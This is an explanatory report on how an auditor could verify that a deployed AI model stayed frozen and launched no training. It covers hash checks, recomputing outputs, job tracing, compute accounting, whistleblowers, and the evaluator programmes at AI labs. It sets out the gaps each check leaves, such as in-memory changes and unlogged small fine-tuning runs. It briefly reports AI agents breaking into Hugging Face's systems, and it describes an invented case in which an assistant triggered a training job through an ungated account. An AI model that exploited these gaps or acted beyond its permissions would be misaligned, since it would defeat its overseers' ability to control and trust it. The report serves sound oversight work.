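| Company with a motive to slant its reports | Hashes that the auditor computes, exact recomputation, job tracing, storage scans, outside bills, interviews | Administrator's view, a sealed machine, server-room visits and a free choice of interviewees |
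| State willing to cheat | Network taps, power meters, memory wipes, chip registries, intelligence | Permanent control of the building's boundary and equipment that both sides have inspected |

An audit of the first kind could start within weeks, since it uses ordinary software and the operator does much of the work. The second kind needs a sealed machine and fuller logs than most clusters keep, but most of the tools for it already exist. The third depends on devices that are still prototypes or haven't been built.

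Each row includes the less demanding checks from the row above, but the auditor takes over work that the operator did. For instance, the operator's own hash becomes useful again as a quick daily test once the auditor repeats it at random.

### Evidence from people

An engineer who knows about a violation can reveal it even when every log looks right. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for AI agreements, each of which could in principle work alone. Three depend on equipment: security features in the chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

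The human layers work because large groups struggle to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be more than 99% with 287 people and about 6% with three.

Human sources are weakest for the smallest violations, because one engineer could fine-tune the assistant alone. Baker and colleagues doubt that these human layers would be robust for small-scale deployment. They also expect AI to reduce the number of people involved in AI development, and a laboratory whose assistant does much of its engineering may already have fewer witnesses. The human layers are more useful for detecting a long-running practice, such as giving researchers a better model every night for months.

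Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, a whistleblower programme would let employees confidentially read some of the claims their employer has made to the auditor. For example, an engineer who trained a model could see that the company had declared the job as an evaluation. Regular in-person meetings would make it harder for the employer to keep staff away from the auditor, and anonymity or financial rewards could encourage staff to speak.

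Interviews can expose a violation even when nobody intends to reveal it. The auditor could ask several engineers separately which accounts can start jobs without going through the gateway, then compare their answers with the list from the first day. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect company secrets. They note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but they don't recommend developing them, because governments and employers could abuse the technology.

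Intelligence gathering is an option only for states. It can work without the other side's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

Penalties for lying give this evidence more weight. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits large AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their published safety frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. An operator could therefore include in its framework a promise to keep the assistant frozen, and a knowingly false claim that it had kept the promise would then be unlawful.

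SB 53's main whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only runs the cluster might not qualify. The audit agreement should extend the same protection to everyone who can load weights or start jobs.

### Who could do this now

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company committed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

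*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The clause on auditors covers whether the controls work as intended and does not mention weights or job logs.

#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic has come closest to granting the access that an audit of a frozen assistant would need. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them and compares the arrangement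 to regulators placing inspectors permanently in large banks.

METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information among the subjects still off limits, and an auditor has to run the architecture to recompute an output. A sealed machine that returned only "match" or "no match" might satisfy both sides.

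Other evaluators get less. Anthropic's lowest tier allows narrow investigations and requires its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier.

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it will let in staff from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that allow METR to sample outputs from checkpoints of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This access is useful, but it is not the same as hashing the weight files on a server.

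Neither company's reported programme terms mention a right to search the cluster's job logs, though METR's access at Anthropic may be broad enough to include them.

OpenAI's programme is short and has more restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month pilot with a team of six, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week one. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI often approves the assessors and chooses which staff they may speak to. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to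 other employees.

Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Under the same rule, an auditor of a frozen assistant could still act on a tip. If an engineer said that server 12 had been running different weights, the auditor could hash the files on server 12 and publish any mismatch.

The volume of records is another obstacle. METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose outputs were often wrong or overconfident. Comparing hashes and adding up GPU-hours requires only a simple program and very little judgement, so these checks should scale better than reading transcripts.

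The evaluators' independence is also disputed because the companies choose who evaluates them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. Some evaluators argue in an open letter that nobody should serve as a laboratory's evaluator while doing other significant business with it.

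#### Laws and bills

SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require an outside audit or give an auditor access to weights or job logs. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Auditors working under that law would need access to the weights and job logs to check a freeze, because they can't tell from the operator's documents alone which model was running.

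The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in Congress, would set national standards for independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports the bill, which would place outside evaluators in frontier laboratories. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework goes further and would require developers to give qualified auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

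Neither proposal is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the form of any AI legislation is still unclear. For now, a full audit would require an operator to volunteer.

### One invented month

Suppose a laboratory runs a frozen assistant with 100 billion weights on its own cluster of 64 chips. A separate cluster of 1,000 chips handles other research, including lawful training. The auditor moderately distrusts the laboratory, and the audit covers both clusters. The results for June are as follows.

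| Check | Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight hashes at every load and on 16 surprise visits | All match | Changed weight files on those servers at those times | Changes made in memory, and copies elsewhere |
| Recomputation of 3,000 of 210,000 logged outputs | All match | With 95% confidence, another model writing 0.1% or more of the logged outputs | Rarer substitution, and outputs missing from the log |
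| Tracing of 37 training jobs among 9,412 logged jobs | People started 36, and one has no recorded initiator | Other logged training jobs that the assistant started | Unlogged jobs, and training inside interactive sessions |
| Storage scan | Every new weight file matches a logged job | A large undeclared model still on the drives | Deleted or disguised files |
| Compute balance, assistant's cluster | 184 of 46,080 GPU-hours unexplained | A 208-GPU-hour fine-tuning run there | About 44 of the small updates calculated earlier |
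| Compute balance, research cluster | 21,600 of 720,000 GPU-hours unexplained | A hidden run larger than about 3 × 10²² FLOP | About 100 fine-tuning runs of 208 GPU-hours |
| Twelve interviews and an anonymous reporting line | No violation reported | Very little by itself, though a widely known practice is less likely | A secret that a few people keep |

#### Following the unattributed job

The job without an initiator ran on the research cluster on 17 June. It used eight GPUs for 26 minutes, or about 3.5 GPU-hours, and left a 240 MB file. The compute and file size are both consistent with training a small adapter for the assistant, so the auditor investigates.

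1. The scheduler lists the account of an automatic testing system, which runs whenever someone changes the laboratory's code. Nobody had connected that system to the gateway, so the job carried no session identifier.
2. The code archive shows a change 40 seconds before the job started. The assistant made it, in a session that an engineer had opened.
3. The server's power meter shows that the chips were almost idle for 24 of the 26 minutes. Two minutes of full work on eight chips is about 0.27 GPU-hours, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That could still fine-tune the assistant on about 640,000 tokens, so the meter alone doesn't clear the job.
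4. On the sealed machine, the auditor opens the file. It holds the training state of a model with 20 million weights at 12 bytes each, which accounts for the 240 MB. None of its grids of numbers fits the assistant's layers.
5. The auditor reruns the script, whose hash entered the job log when the job started, and gets an identical file. The script trains a tiny model for a few steps to test whether the training code still works.

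The no-training claim is false for June because the assistant triggered a job that trained a model, even though nobody intended it and the result was useless. The auditor reports the job as an exception, and the operator connects the testing system to the gateway. Lawmakers might reasonably exempt tests of this size, but an auditor shouldn't exempt them without such a rule.

If the adapter file had fitted the assistant's layers, the auditor would look for any server that had loaded it and recompute outputs written after 17 June with and without the adapter. If some outputs matched only with the adapter, the freeze claim would also be false. An engineer's insistence that the test was routine would carry little weight against that result.

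### What the auditor can sign

The strongest statement that June's evidence supports would read something like this:

> Between 1 and 30 June, the weight files on the assistant's declared servers matched the baseline record at every load and on 16 unannounced visits. The auditor recomputed 3,000 randomly chosen logged outputs, and all matched. If another model had written 0.1% or more of the logged outputs, this sample would have had at least a 95% chance of including one. People started 36 of the 37 training jobs that the auditor identified. The assistant indirectly started the other, which trained a small test model and did not change the assistant. On one cluster 184 GPU-hours remain unexplained, and on the other 21,600, enough for small fine-tuning runs. The auditor did not search for undeclared machines.

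A company's press office would probably prefer a shorter one:

> The assistant remained frozen throughout June, and no AI-launched training took place on the operator's systems.

The first half of the shorter statement covers every copy of the assistant at every moment, but the auditor checked only the declared servers at particular times and a sample of their outputs. The second half is false because of the job on 17 June. Even without that job, it would be overstated, because other training could account for the unexplained hours.

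The statement "The auditor found no evidence of a violation" is informative only if it comes with a list of the checks, because an auditor who had checked nothing could say the same.

An auditor also needs wording for a claim that may be true but that the operator hasn't shown to be true. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about AI that automates research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey for problems that included sample size and framing, but did not have to prove the opposite conclusion. Similarly, if an operator had lost a week of job logs, the auditor could write that the evidence for that week does not support the no-training claim.

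The statement should also disclose what the auditor was allowed to see. For its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR received unredacted documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that depended on this private evidence, so that readers could tell which ones they had to take on trust.

### How much doubt to accept

Supporters of company audits argue that incomplete checks are worth having now. Baker and colleagues point out that the human layers need little preparation, while the technical ones need years of work. Outside reviewers have also found weaknesses. Before its work at OpenAI, METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities there too. Both companies had invited the reviewers, so these results are weaker evidence of what an audit would find at an operator that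 wanted to hide its errors.

An audit also needs consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says in Broadband Breakfast that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In the invented month, the report on the testing system is useful only if somebody can make the operator fix that system.

The main argument against ever more checking is that it can expose secrets. This was already an issue in the 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven test-ban inspections a year. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements by governments that knew inspectors could also spy, and no technical expert had produced either.

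War on the Rocks cites work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare how easy it is to inspect missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often beside valuable commercial secrets. A data centre falls between the two because it is easy to see from outside, but the same chips may serve research, customers and the military.

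Even limited audit data can reveal more than intended. Regular reports on chip use may show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failures may show how reliable a country's computers are. Better AI will help inspectors find violations and also extract secrets from data they collected years earlier. War on the Rocks therefore recommends that monitoring systems separate the compliance result from all other data and let the inspected side verify what data left the site. It concedes that whether this can work against a hostile state is still conjecture.

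The auditor could test more strictly whether the assistant stayed frozen by recomputing ten times as many outputs on a sealed machine that reported only whether each one matched, and would learn almost nothing more about the company. To reduce doubt about the no-training claim, the auditor has to examine what the research cluster was doing, which may be what the company or the state most wants to hide. A government could therefore demand strict proof that the assistant stayed frozen and still accept considerable doubt about small training jobs elsewhere.
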